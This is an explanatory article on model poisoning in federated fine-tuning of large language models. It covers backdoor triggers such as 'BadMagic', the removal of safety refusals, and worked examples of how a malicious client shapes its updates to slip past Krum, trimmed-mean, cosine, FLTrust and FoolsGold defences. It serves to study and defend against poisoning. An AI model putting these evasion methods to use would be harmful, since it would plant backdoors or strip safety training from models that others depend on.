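# Model poisoning in federated fine-tuning of large language models, and the limits of distance and similarity defences

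## Federated fine-tuning of language models and how a client can poison it

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own machine and sends a central server only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines the changes and sends the updated model back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because photos and typed messages are often too private or too large to copy to a data centre.

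Federated fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a pretrained large language model. Few clients have the resources to train such a model from scratch, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues point out in *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), so research in this area mostly concerns adapting existing ones. For example, a group of hospitals could adapt an open model to clinical notes that they are not allowed to share with each other.

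Federated fine-tuning is vulnerable because the server never sees the clients' data and has to take each client's contribution largely on trust. In a model poisoning attack, a malicious client sends a harmful update, produced either by training on bad data or by computing the update directly. The usual defences compare the updates and discard or shrink the outliers. Whether that can work depends on the updates that honest clients send.

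### One training round

At the start of a round the server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current parameters. Each client runs a few steps of ordinary training on its own data. It then subtracts the parameters it started with from the parameters it ended with, and the difference, written out as one long vector, is its update. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the global model. This is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

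wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here wₜ is the global model at round t, Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples that client holds, and n is the total across participating clients. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of whole models instead of differences, which is equivalent because every client starts from the same wₜ. They also found that the common start affects how well averaging works. Averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but a better model than either network when they had started from the same values.

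Take a toy model with two parameters and three clients:

| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.02, −0.01) |
| 2 | 300 | 0.3 | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.12, 0.03) |
| 3 | 600 | 0.6 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.06, 0.12) |
| Global update | 1,000 | 1.0 | | (0.20, 0.14) |

Suppose client 1 is malicious and wants the global model to move exactly backwards, by (−0.20, −0.14). The other two clients contribute (0.18, 0.15) between them, so client 1 must contribute (−0.38, −0.29). Dividing by its weight of 0.1 gives the update it should send, (−3.8, −2.9). The global model then moves exactly as client 1 wanted, even though client 1 has only a tenth of the data. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) states that, in general, one compromised client can move a plain average anywhere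 it likes.

This update has a length of about 4.8, while the longest honest one has a length of about 0.4, so any server that compared lengths would catch it. Krum and other robust aggregation rules make comparisons of this kind, and an attacker who expects them will send a smaller update and repeat it over many rounds.

### How large an update is

In full fine-tuning, clients retrain every parameter, so each update to a seven-billion-parameter model contains seven billion numbers. Federations seldom do this, because every client would need the hardware to train the whole model and the bandwidth to send it each round. Jiang and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as mainly a reference point for less demanding methods. Nearly all the experiments on poisoned language models use one such method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

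Most of a language model consists of large weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin ones:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number such as 8 or 32. Clients train only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

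Retraining the full matrix would mean changing d × k numbers. The two thin matrices contain r × (d + k) numbers, according to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), which covers the general case where d and k differ. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows at rank 32, that is 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues usually adapted two matrices per layer, the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another. LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so adapting two matrices in each would take 64 × 262,144 = 16,777,216 numbers. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for its rank-32 updates and more than 6.7 billion parameters for the whole model, so the update is about a quarter of one per cent as long as the model.

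A larger model can have a smaller update. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B at rank 8 with 3.41 million trainable parameters, which again matches adapting the query and value matrices. The value matrix in this model maps 4,096 inputs to only 1,024 outputs, so each layer needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 106,496 parameters, and 32 layers need 3,407,872.

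So "billion-parameter" usually describes the frozen model, not the vector the server inspects. The size of the frozen model doesn't reliably predict the length of that vector either. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by training 4.7 million numbers, and on three benchmarks it did about as well as with full fine-tuning. That update is shorter than the rank-32 update for LLaMA2-7B. One of the small networks for reading handwritten digits in McMahan and colleagues' original experiments had 1,663,370 parameters, all of them trainable. A rank-8 update of Llama 3.1 8B is only about twice as long as an update of that network.

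Chen and colleagues cite the 16.8 million dimensions as an obstacle to detection in their own right. They may be right, but any problem caused by length alone would come from having millions of dimensions rather than billions, and would already have affected the small image models of 2016.

*Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the one exception. It defines a client's update as the product BA, flattened into a vector. For the LLaMA2-7B adapters above, that vector would have 1.07 billion entries, all determined by the 16.8 million numbers in A and B.

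### How many attackers, and what they can see

Results on poisoning mean little without a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker. The first assumption is how many clients the attacker controls. Fang and colleagues allow any number under half, because a majority could easily manipulate the model. Experiments on language models often come close to that limit. Chen and colleagues make up to four of ten clients malicious, and Tao and colleagues between two and five of ten. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), the study that most directly concerns safety training, uses three of ten.

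Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, consider such proportions absurd for phones, since a quarter of the users of Google's Gboard keyboard would be about 250 million devices. They estimate that an attacker could in practice control at most 0.1% of clients when only tampering with data, and 0.01% when breaking into each device to alter its updates. These limits don't apply to a federation of institutions, where one dishonest member out of twenty is already 5%. Chen and colleagues expect language-model federations to have a few dozen to a few hundred institutional members. Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt, however, that institutions bound by contract and using professionally maintained software would often attack each other this way.

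When only some clients are sampled in each round, attackers can form a majority in a round even if they are a minority overall. Ye and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both draw three of their ten clients in each round. If three of the ten are malicious, 22 of the 120 possible draws contain at least two of them, so the attackers form a majority in about 18% of rounds. With five malicious clients, they form a majority in half of all rounds. A defence that assumes most updates are honest is wrong in those rounds. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by having all ten clients take part in every round.

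The second assumption concerns how much the attacker knows. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), which experiments on classifiers rather than language models, assumes an attacker with little knowledge. Each malicious client sees only its own data, its own training code and the global models that the server sends out, and it has no contact with anyone else. It first trains honestly on its clean data to learn what a harmless update would look like. It then adds a fixed harmful direction to that update, at a strength it estimates from past global models.

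Even this attacker can work out the average of the other clients' updates if it knows its own weight. Under FedAvg, the difference between two successive global models is the weighted average of all the updates, so the attacker can subtract its own share. In the toy example, client 1 would recover (0.20, 0.17) as the average of its two peers' updates. It can't recover how far apart those two updates are, which would be the most useful thing to know if the server looks for outliers.

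Other authors assume that the attacker knows more. Fang and colleagues distinguish partial knowledge, where the attacker can pool the data and models of all the clients it controls, from full knowledge, where it has those of every client. They use full knowledge to find the worst case and admit that it has limited use in practice. Cai and colleagues let the attacker observe the individual updates of some honest clients as well as the global update. This is a strong assumption, because FedAvg does not send one client's update to another, so the attacker would have to intercept them. Those updates would give the attacker a direct sample of what it has to imitate. Attackers may also know which aggregation rule the server uses. An adaptive attacker is one that knows the defence and designs its update against it.

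### What the attacker wants

The older literature mostly studies attackers who want to make the model worse at everything. Fang and colleagues study such attacks on image classifiers, among others, and Cai and colleagues study them on language models that sort news articles and questions by topic. Ordinary accuracy tests can reveal the damage, at least if the operator knows what accuracy to expect. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that often nobody knows this, so a loss of a few percentage points could go unnoticed for a long time.

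A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger. Chen and colleagues use triggers such as the made-up word "BadMagic" or the phrase "Current year: 2024". When asked to name five popular musical instruments, a poisoned model lists five, but it replies with an insult if the trigger is added to the request. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For backdoors, it is measured both with and without the trigger.

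The third goal applies only to language models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. Ye and colleagues' attacker wants the model to stop refusing them, with no trigger needed, and otherwise stay as helpful as before. In practice this goal overlaps with the previous one. When Chen and colleagues tried to plant backdoors that would switch off refusals in LLaMA2-7B, the undefended model complied with 43 to 57% of harmful requests with the trigger and 40 to 47% without it, which means the attack had largely removed the safety training.

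### Bad data or a crafted update

A malicious client can pursue any of these goals in two ways. In data poisoning, it changes its training data and then trains as instructed. Ye and colleagues' attackers do this with pairs of harmful questions and harmful answers, which they take from public safety datasets or generate with another language model. The client can also compute its update directly, producing a crafted update, as client 1 did in the toy example. Fang and colleagues use "model poisoning" only for crafted updates, but the wider sense, which covers both methods, suits language models better because so many attacks on them use only bad data. Some attacks combine the two methods. For example, Chen and colleagues' attackers train on data that is half poisoned and then multiply the update by 1.2.

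Data poisoning limits the updates an attacker can submit to those that training can produce, while writing the update directly removes that limit. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of data will make the gradient 7, but an attacker who writes the update by hand can enter any number. That attacker must also decide where to place the crafted update among the honest ones, and may choose badly. Data poisoning avoids this decision because the update comes from real training, though on text the operator would not want. The update may resemble the honest ones without being designed to.

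### Honest clients that differ

Client datasets are heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), when they differ in content or proportions. McMahan and colleagues regarded this as normal because what one person types on a phone does not represent what everyone types. Clients training a language model can also have different tasks. Jiang and colleagues mention question answering, classification and translation as tasks that pull a shared model in different directions.

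Honest clients can send conflicting updates because they train on different kinds of text. A hospital's notes might read "pt c/o SOB x3d, CXR clear", while a law firm's files might read "the Lessee shall indemnify and hold harmless the Lessor". Training on the notes makes clipped abbreviations more likely, while training on the files makes long formal clauses more likely. If both updates change the same parameters, they may well do so in opposite directions. Either client might look like an outlier in a federation made up mostly of the other kind.

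Researchers rarely have data from real clients such as hospitals and law firms, so they simulate the differences between clients. They sort one dataset into groups and draw each client's mix of groups at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions that add up to one. Smaller values of the Dirichlet parameter α make the mixes more uneven. With five groups, each group makes up 20% of a client's data on average. The standard deviation around that average is about 2 percentage points at α = 100, 17 points at α = 0.9 and 33 points at α = 0.1, where many clients' data comes almost entirely from one or two groups.

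The parameter α does not measure how different the groups are. Chen and colleagues use α = 0.9 in their main experiments, which suggests a fairly uneven split, but their five groups are divided by text length. Clients with short texts and clients with long texts from the same collection probably differ much less than the hospital and the law firm. Ye and colleagues come somewhat closer to real variety in one analysis, where three pairs of honest clients hold three different instruction datasets.

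An honest client's data can resemble an attacker's. A firm that tests computer networks for weaknesses might contribute thousands of detailed answers to questions about breaking into them. Its update would make the model more willing to answer such questions, and so would the update of a client that wanted to destroy the safety training. Ye and colleagues expect even updates from ordinary data to look like malicious ones, because training on either ordinary or harmful answers rewards a full, direct reply without refusal. Tao and colleagues, working with much the same datasets, report that a simple classifier can separate the two kinds of update after training on labelled examples. Chen and colleagues think malicious clients stand out because they resemble one another too closely. It is still unsettled whether a server that holds only the updates can tell an unusual honest client from a malicious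 one.

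## How distance and similarity rules judge an update

A server that sees only updates can do little except compare them with one another. Later studies of poisoned language models mostly test rules for doing this that researchers proposed between 2017 and 2021. These rules are standard baselines, not the best defences now available. For example, *Robust Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning via Layer-based Aggregation* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses three of them as baselines.

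Nearly all of the rules assume that honest updates form one cluster and that malicious updates lie outside it. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models*, call this the key assumption behind both distance and similarity defences. The assumption comes from distributed training in which every machine draws its data at random from the same pool. Honest machines then all estimate the same gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model, and their estimates differ only by sampling noise. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) attributes this assumption to the whole field of distributed learning, including all the defences. In a federation, each client's data come from its own setting rather than from a shared pool.

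Suppose four honest clients and one malicious client, all with equal weight, each send an update of two numbers. The first number changes a parameter that helps with the shared task, and all five clients want to raise it. The second changes a parameter that is useless for the task, so the honest values scatter around zero, but that parameter controls some behaviour the attacker wants.

| Client | Update | Length | Krum score | Cosine with the median |
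|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 3 | (1.3, 0.2) | 1.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 4 | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| 5 (malicious) | (1.0, 4.0) | 4.12 | 29.74 | 0.34 |

The honest updates average (1.0, 0.0). Including client 5's update changes the plain average to (1.0, 0.8), so the second number of the global update measures the harm.

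### Rules that measure distance

Krum comes from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. ("Byzantine" is the computer-science term for a machine that may behave in any way at all.) The server gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ

n is the number of clients in the round, and f is the number of malicious clients the server wants to tolerate. The server uses the update with the lowest score as the global update and discards the rest. With n = 5 and f = 1, each score covers two neighbours. Client 4 has the lowest score, 0.07, which is the sum of its squared distances to client 2 (0.02) and client 1 (0.05). Its update, (0.9, −0.1), becomes the global update.

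The score leaves out distant updates because two attackers could otherwise defeat it together. One would send an update extreme enough to drag the average far from the honest clients' updates. The other would send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to the whole set.

Krum wastes the work of all clients but one. Multi-Krum averages several updates instead. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the server picks an update by Krum, removes it from the list and repeats. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) implements a simpler version, which computes the scores once, drops the f updates with the highest scores and averages the rest.

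Krum can select an update that is close to the others overall but far from them in one parameter. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) therefore introduced Bulyan, which adds a second stage. Bulyan first selects n − 2f updates by running Krum repeatedly. Then, for each parameter, it averages only the n − 4f values closest to the median of the selected updates' values.

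Other rules treat each parameter separately from the start. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two of them. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the values, removes a share β from each end and averages the rest. In the example, the sorted values of the second parameter are −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 4.0. With β = 0.2, the server removes one value from each end, and the remaining three average 0.07. Across both parameters, the trimmed mean is (0.97, 0.07) and the median is (1.0, 0.1). Yin and colleagues tested both rules on a digit classifier trained by 40 machines, 5% of which had wrong labels. Accuracy was 76.8% with plain averaging, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean, compared with 88.0% with no attack.

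The geometric median also looks for a middle, but treats each update as a single point. It is the point z that minimises the weighted sum of distances to all the clients:

z = argmin Σₖ αₖ ‖z − Δₖ‖

Because the distances are not squared, a distant update pulls on the geometric median no harder than a nearby one. In the example, the geometric median is exactly client 1's update, (1.0, 0.1), and it would stay there if client 5 sent (1.0, 4,000). *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses the geometric median in a method called RFA. The server starts from an estimate, divides each client's weight by the distance between that client's update and the estimate, takes the weighted average of the updates as the new estimate, and repeats. *FedSECA* (2024) uses three repetitions. Every step is an ordinary weighted average, so RFA can run under secure aggregation,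 a form of encryption that shows the server only combined updates. However, RFA assumes that clients follow the averaging procedure even when their updates are malicious.

Norm clipping doesn't try to identify anyone. It shortens every update longer than a limit c to exactly that length:

Δᵢ ← Δᵢ · min(1, c / ‖Δᵢ‖)

If c is 1.00, the median length in the example, client 5's update shrinks to (0.24, 0.97) and the harm falls from 0.80 to 0.19.

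DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, is a spectral rule that Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr proposed in 2021. The server takes a random subset of the parameters, subtracts the average update, and finds the line along which the updates spread out most (the top singular vector of the centred updates). Each update's score is its squared position on that line. The server drops the updates with the highest scores, repeats this with other random subsets, and averages the updates it never dropped. In the example, nearly all the spread is in the second number. Client 5 scores about 10.2, and no honest client scores much above 1.0. But in a federation of hospitals and law firms, the widest spread might come from the difference between those two groups rather than from an attacker.

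### Rules that measure direction

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The simplest similarity-based rule rejects every update whose cosine similarity with a reference vector falls below a threshold. The plain average is a poor reference because the attacker can move it. If client 5 sent (−9, 0), the average would be (−1, 0), and all four honest updates would seem to point the wrong way. The table above uses the coordinate-wise median as the reference, and with a threshold of 0.9 the server rejects only client 5's update.

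Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, get their reference from outside the federation. The server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains on it to produce its own update Δ₀. Each client receives a trust score, TSᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀)). The server then rescales all the updates to the length of Δ₀ and averages them by trust:

Δ = (1 / Σⱼ TSⱼ) · Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) · Δᵢ

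If Δ₀ were (1, 0) in the example, client 5 would have a trust score of 0.24 and the global update would be (0.94, 0.03). Cao and colleagues report that, with fewer than 100 root examples, FLTrust withstood adaptive attackers who controlled 40 to 60% of clients. They tested it on image classification and on recognising human activities from phone sensors. A root dataset works only if it roughly matches the clients' training data. A hundred labelled digits are probably enough for digit recognition, but a hundred examples seem unlikely to be enough when clients are adapting a language model to clinical notes, contracts and code.

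*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) needs no outside data. It computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of clients' models. The HDBSCAN clustering algorithm then groups models that lie close together and marks the rest as outliers. The server keeps the majority cluster, clips its updates to the median length of all the clients' updates, and adds random noise to the result. Nguyen and colleagues concede that clustering cannot catch every backdoored model, because an attacker fully controls the angle and length of its update. They rely on the clipping and noise to weaken whatever gets through. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) still begins with the same clustering filter and sets the minimum cluster size at half of the clients.

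### How many malicious clients each rule tolerates

| Rule | Condition on f malicious clients among n | Largest f when n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 3 |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 ≤ n | 1 |
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean | f < n/2 | 4 |
| Geometric median | Less than half of the total weight | 4, with equal weights |
| FLAME, DnC | f < n/2 | 4 |
| Norm clipping | No cut-off, but harm grows with f | – |
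| FLTrust | None, if the root data match the clients' data | – |

The trimmed mean also requires β to be at least the malicious share, so the operator needs an upper bound on that share. Krum, Bulyan and DnC need a similar estimate, but the median, the geometric median and FLTrust do not.

The number of malicious clients Multi-Krum can tolerate depends on how many updates, q, the server averages. Blanchard and colleagues' condition is 2f + 2 < n − q. With n = 100 clients, of which f = 20 are malicious, the server can average up to 57 updates. With 40 malicious clients, it can average only 17. Fung and colleagues give a flat limit of 33% for Multi-Krum, which doesn't follow from this condition.

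Language-model experiments use federations small enough for these limits to matter. Chen and colleagues' hardest setting, with four malicious clients out of ten, is outside Krum's guarantee. The experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues have only three clients in each round, too few for Krum's guarantee to cover even one attacker.

Keeping the malicious share below a rule's limit doesn't eliminate the harm. For the geometric median, Pillutla and colleagues cite a classical bound. If θ is the malicious share of the weight, the result is at most 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) times as far from any target point, such as the ideal model, as the farthest honest client is. That factor is about 2.7 when θ is 20% and 6 when θ is 40%. The guarantee therefore weakens as the honest clients get farther apart. Krum's guarantee likewise requires the noise in honest updates to be small compared with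 the gradient, which gets harder to satisfy as the number of parameters grows.

FLTrust doesn't need a limit on f because it has a trusted reference, but its proof assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the function training minimises is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this second condition.

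### Moving the malicious update closer

In the example, client 5 did not try to evade the rules. Suppose it now keeps the first number in its update at 1.0 and lowers the second until each rule accepts the update.

Under Krum, client 5 has to lower its value to just below 0.1 to be selected. At 0.09 its score is 0.046, the lowest of the five, and its update becomes the global update. The trimmed mean has no such threshold. It gives 0.07 whether client 5 sends 0.2 or 4.0, because trimming an extreme value from the top of the list leaves client 3's 0.2 in the average.

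Client 5 passes the cosine threshold with the update (1, 0.6), and the harm is then 0.12. Since cosine ignores length, client 5 can multiply this update by ten and pass again. The average becomes (2.8, 1.2), which is worse than the result of the original attack with no defence. FLAME and FLTrust therefore also control length. FLTrust never rejects client 5 outright in this example, and the attacker does the most harm at an angle of about 45 degrees to the server's update, because a smaller angle makes the update less harmful and a larger one lowers its trust score too much.

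| Rule | Client 5 sends | Global update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1, 4) | (1.00, 0.80) |
| Krum | (1, 0.09) | (1.00, 0.09) |
| Trimmed mean | (1, 0.2) or higher | (0.97, 0.07) |
| Cosine threshold | (1, 0.6) | (1.00, 0.12) |
| Cosine threshold | (10, 6) | (2.80, 1.20) |
| Cosine threshold, then clipping to the median length | (10, 6) | (0.91, 0.09) |
| FLTrust | (1, 1) | (0.94, 0.09) |

Every rule except the bare cosine threshold cuts the harm to about a tenth of its original size. The remaining harm is smaller than the 0.2 that client 3 contributes honestly, so no rule could remove it without also removing ordinary variation. It can still accumulate, because the attacker's values always point the same way, while honest values cancel out over time. If nothing pulls the parameter back, nine rounds at 0.09 do as much damage as the crude attack did in one. These figures come from an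 example with two parameters and a tidy cluster of honest updates, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the harm to a real model.

Multi-Krum behaves differently. Fung and colleagues' version would drop one of the five updates here and average the other four, although five clients are too few for the formal guarantee. When the attacker, client 5, sends (1, 0.4), its update scores 0.22 and client 3's scores 0.23, so the server drops client 3's update and keeps the attacker's.

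### Too different or too similar

Client 3 is honest, and its update is larger than the others only because of its data. Rules that treat disagreement with the majority as suspicious will penalise honest clients with rare data the most, such as the only law firm in a federation of hospitals.

Losing such a client can seriously harm the model. In experiments by Fung and colleagues, ten honest clients each held images of a single digit. The client with all the 1s necessarily sends an unusual update, and if the server drops it, no other honest client can train the model to recognise 1s. Multi-Krum did especially badly in this setting. It removed honest clients because their updates varied more widely than the attackers' updates.

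Fung and colleagues concluded that the server should distrust similarity instead. Their attacker uses sybils, which are multiple fake clients under one person's control. Because sybils pursue the same goal, their updates should resemble one another more than the updates of honest clients with different data do. FoolsGold, the defence built on this idea, works as follows:

1. For each client i, the server adds up all the updates it has ever sent, giving a history Hᵢ.
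2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of histories. For neural networks it uses only the output layer.
3. If client j has a closer match somewhere than client i has, the server reduces the similarity it counts against i. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
4. Client i's weight is one minus its highest remaining similarity to any other client.
5. The server divides all the weights by the largest one, then stretches them so that most end up near 0 or 1.

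FoolsGold needs no limit on the number of attackers. In one test with 990 sybils and ten honest clients, it still blocked the attack. It is weak against a single attacker, because no other client sends similar updates. If FoolsGold judged the five original updates in the example by one round alone, each honest client's highest cosine similarity to another client would be at least 0.99, while client 5's would be 0.39. Client 5 would get a weight of 1 and the honest clients 0. The global update would be (1, 4), five times as harmful as with no defence. Fung and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend pairing FoolsGold with a rule such as Multi-Krum.

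The example is an unusually difficult case for FoolsGold, because two-number updates trained towards the same goal will almost always point in similar directions. When Fung and colleagues gave all the honest clients uniform samples of the same images, the randomness of training kept their updates distinct enough for the defence to work, and attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. On network-traffic data, however, FoolsGold penalised an honest client for appearing to collude with a lone attacker. Honest clients with nearly identical data are most at risk. For example, FoolsGold could treat two hospitals in one chain that fill in the same discharge template as one attacker with two accounts.

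Yan and colleagues also treat high similarity as a warning sign, but they check each layer of the network separately. Their method, FedRoLA, flags clients with a similarity index of at least 0.9. If it finds none, it lowers the threshold in steps of 0.1. FedRoLA then combines the layers' results by vote to identify malicious clients. On small image, text and sensor models, it caught 92.8% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 6.4% of honest ones, compared with averages of 67.3% and 33.4% for existing defences. FedGraph, Chen and colleagues' defence for language models, also looks for clients that are too similar.

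Attackers who expect such a check can make their updates less alike. Fung and colleagues describe two sybils that would otherwise both send the update a. Instead, they share a random vector ζ, and one sends a + ζ while the other sends a − ζ. The noise cancels when the server adds the two updates, so their sum is still 2a. But noise strong enough to hide the resemblance also makes both updates longer and moves them away from the honest ones, which could expose them to a rule that measures distance.

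## What theory says about many parameters and differing data

The example in the previous section had two parameters, while a real update has millions. Mathematically, the higher number of parameters explains less of the failure of distance-based rules on language models than authors often claim, and differences between honest clients explain more.

### Why distances grow with dimension

Suppose every honest client sends the true gradient g plus random noise, independent in each parameter, with standard deviation σ. Two honest updates then differ in each parameter by an amount whose square averages 2σ². Adding this up over d parameters gives

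E‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² = 2dσ²

so two honest updates typically lie σ√(2d) apart, and each lies about σ√d from g. The rank-32 update of LLaMA2-7B has d = 16,777,216, whose square root is 4,096. With σ = 1, honest updates are about 4,096 from g and 5,793 from each other.

The same square root appears in Krum's guarantee. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum works if 2f + 2 < n and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

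where η depends only on the number of clients n and the number of malicious ones f:

η(n, f) = √( 2 ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

For ten clients, three of them malicious, η is about 9.1, and the gradient then has to be longer than 37,000σ. Dividing both sides by √d turns this into a condition on the typical parameter, whose gradient must be about nine times its noise. Extra parameters make the condition harder to meet when they add mostly noise, but not when they add as much gradient as the existing ones.

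Larger training batches reduce the noise only in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so a ninefold reduction takes 81 times as many examples. The gradient also shrinks as the model approaches an optimum, so the condition eventually fails in a small model too. Bulyan has the same problem because its condition is the same as Krum's, according to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021).

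When noise dominates, the attacker's best position is near the average of the honest updates. The squared distance from that average to each honest update is only about dσ², half the usual squared distance between two honest updates. The attacker can therefore add a harmful change of length almost σ√d to the average and still be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. *Fall of Empires* (2019) uses this in an attack where the attackers send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number. It proves that, under certain conditions and with as many attackers as Krum allows, Krum's expected output points against the true gradient.

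### Spending the whole allowance on one parameter

Euclidean distance combines the differences across all parameters into one number, so it doesn't show which parameters differ. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* points out that when honest updates differ slightly on each of d parameters, an attacker can shift a single parameter by an amount of order √d while staying about as far from the honest updates as they are from each other.

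In the example with σ = 1, the attacker could copy the honest average and add 4,000 to a single parameter. The resulting update would be about 5,725 from each honest update, slightly less than the usual distance of 5,793 between honest updates, although honest values of that parameter almost never differ from the average by more than five. Krum's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it only ensures that the expected output points within 90 degrees of the true gradient, and a vector can do that even if one parameter is far off.

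Bulyan's second stage, which checks each parameter separately, drops the 4,000 even if the first stage accepted the update. The error left in any parameter is then of the same order as the noise in honest clients' updates to that parameter.

Many small changes still get through. Adding half a standard deviation to every parameter produces a change 2,048 standard deviations long, yet no single value looks unusual. *A Little Is Enough* uses changes of this kind in its attack and reports that the attack also works against Bulyan. It also notes that in very high dimensions even the best honest client has a few parameters far from the mean. If the noise is normally distributed, about ten of the 16.8 million values in each honest update lie more than five standard deviations from the mean, so a server can't reject a client over one extreme value.

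### Whether noise alone hides an attacker

These attackers choose every number in their updates. A less careful attacker might train as the other clients do, then add a harmful shift of length 500, spread evenly over all the parameters. This shifts each parameter by 0.12 standard deviations, which is too small for a trimmed mean to detect.

A server that measures distances would easily detect the shift. The squared distance between two honest updates averages 33.6 million, but its standard deviation is only about 11,600, because the random deviations of so many parameters largely cancel out. The shift adds 250,000, or about 22 standard deviations. This raises the distance itself by less than half a per cent, from 5,793 to 5,814, but distances between honest updates vary much less than that.

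The calculation assumes that all clients' updates have the same expected length. If their squared lengths instead vary by 5% from client to client (about 2.5% in length), the standard deviation of the squared distance rises to about 1.2 million. The same shift is then a fifth of a standard deviation, which is too small for the server to detect.

The table gives the longest shift that stays within three standard deviations of the average squared distance, for three sizes of update: a small digit-recognition network, the rank-32 update and full fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter model.

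| Parameters | Typical distance between honest updates | Longest hidden shift, noise only | Longest hidden shift, squared lengths vary by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66 million | 1,824 | 105 (5.7% of the distance) | 594 (33%) |
| 16.8 million | 5,793 | 186 (3.2%) | 1,887 (33%) |
| 6.7 billion | 115,800 | 833 (0.7%) | 37,700 (33%) |

When clients' updates differ only by noise, the shift an attacker can hide grows with the fourth root of the number of parameters, d, while the distances between updates grow with the square root. The hidden shift therefore shrinks relative to those distances as parameters are added. When clients' data also differ, it stays at a third of the distance at every model size. Adding parameters increases the absolute size of the shift an attacker can hide, but differences between clients keep it large relative to the distances.

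Two things weaken the result in the noise-only column. First, an attacker who writes its update by hand can scale down its own noise. Shrinking it by 0.75% takes 250,000 off the squared distance, which exactly cancels the shift. An attacker who only poisons its data can't control its noise this way. Second, the noise in real updates is unlikely to be independent across parameters. If it varied equally along just 1,600 directions, chance alone would produce the standard deviation of 1.2 million, even if the clients did not differ. Noise with fewer independent directions therefore makes an attacker harder to detect with a distance test.

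### The floor set by differing data

Better statistics cannot eliminate the problem of clients having different data, because in the worst case the server lacks the information to solve it. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves this by describing two situations that the server cannot distinguish.

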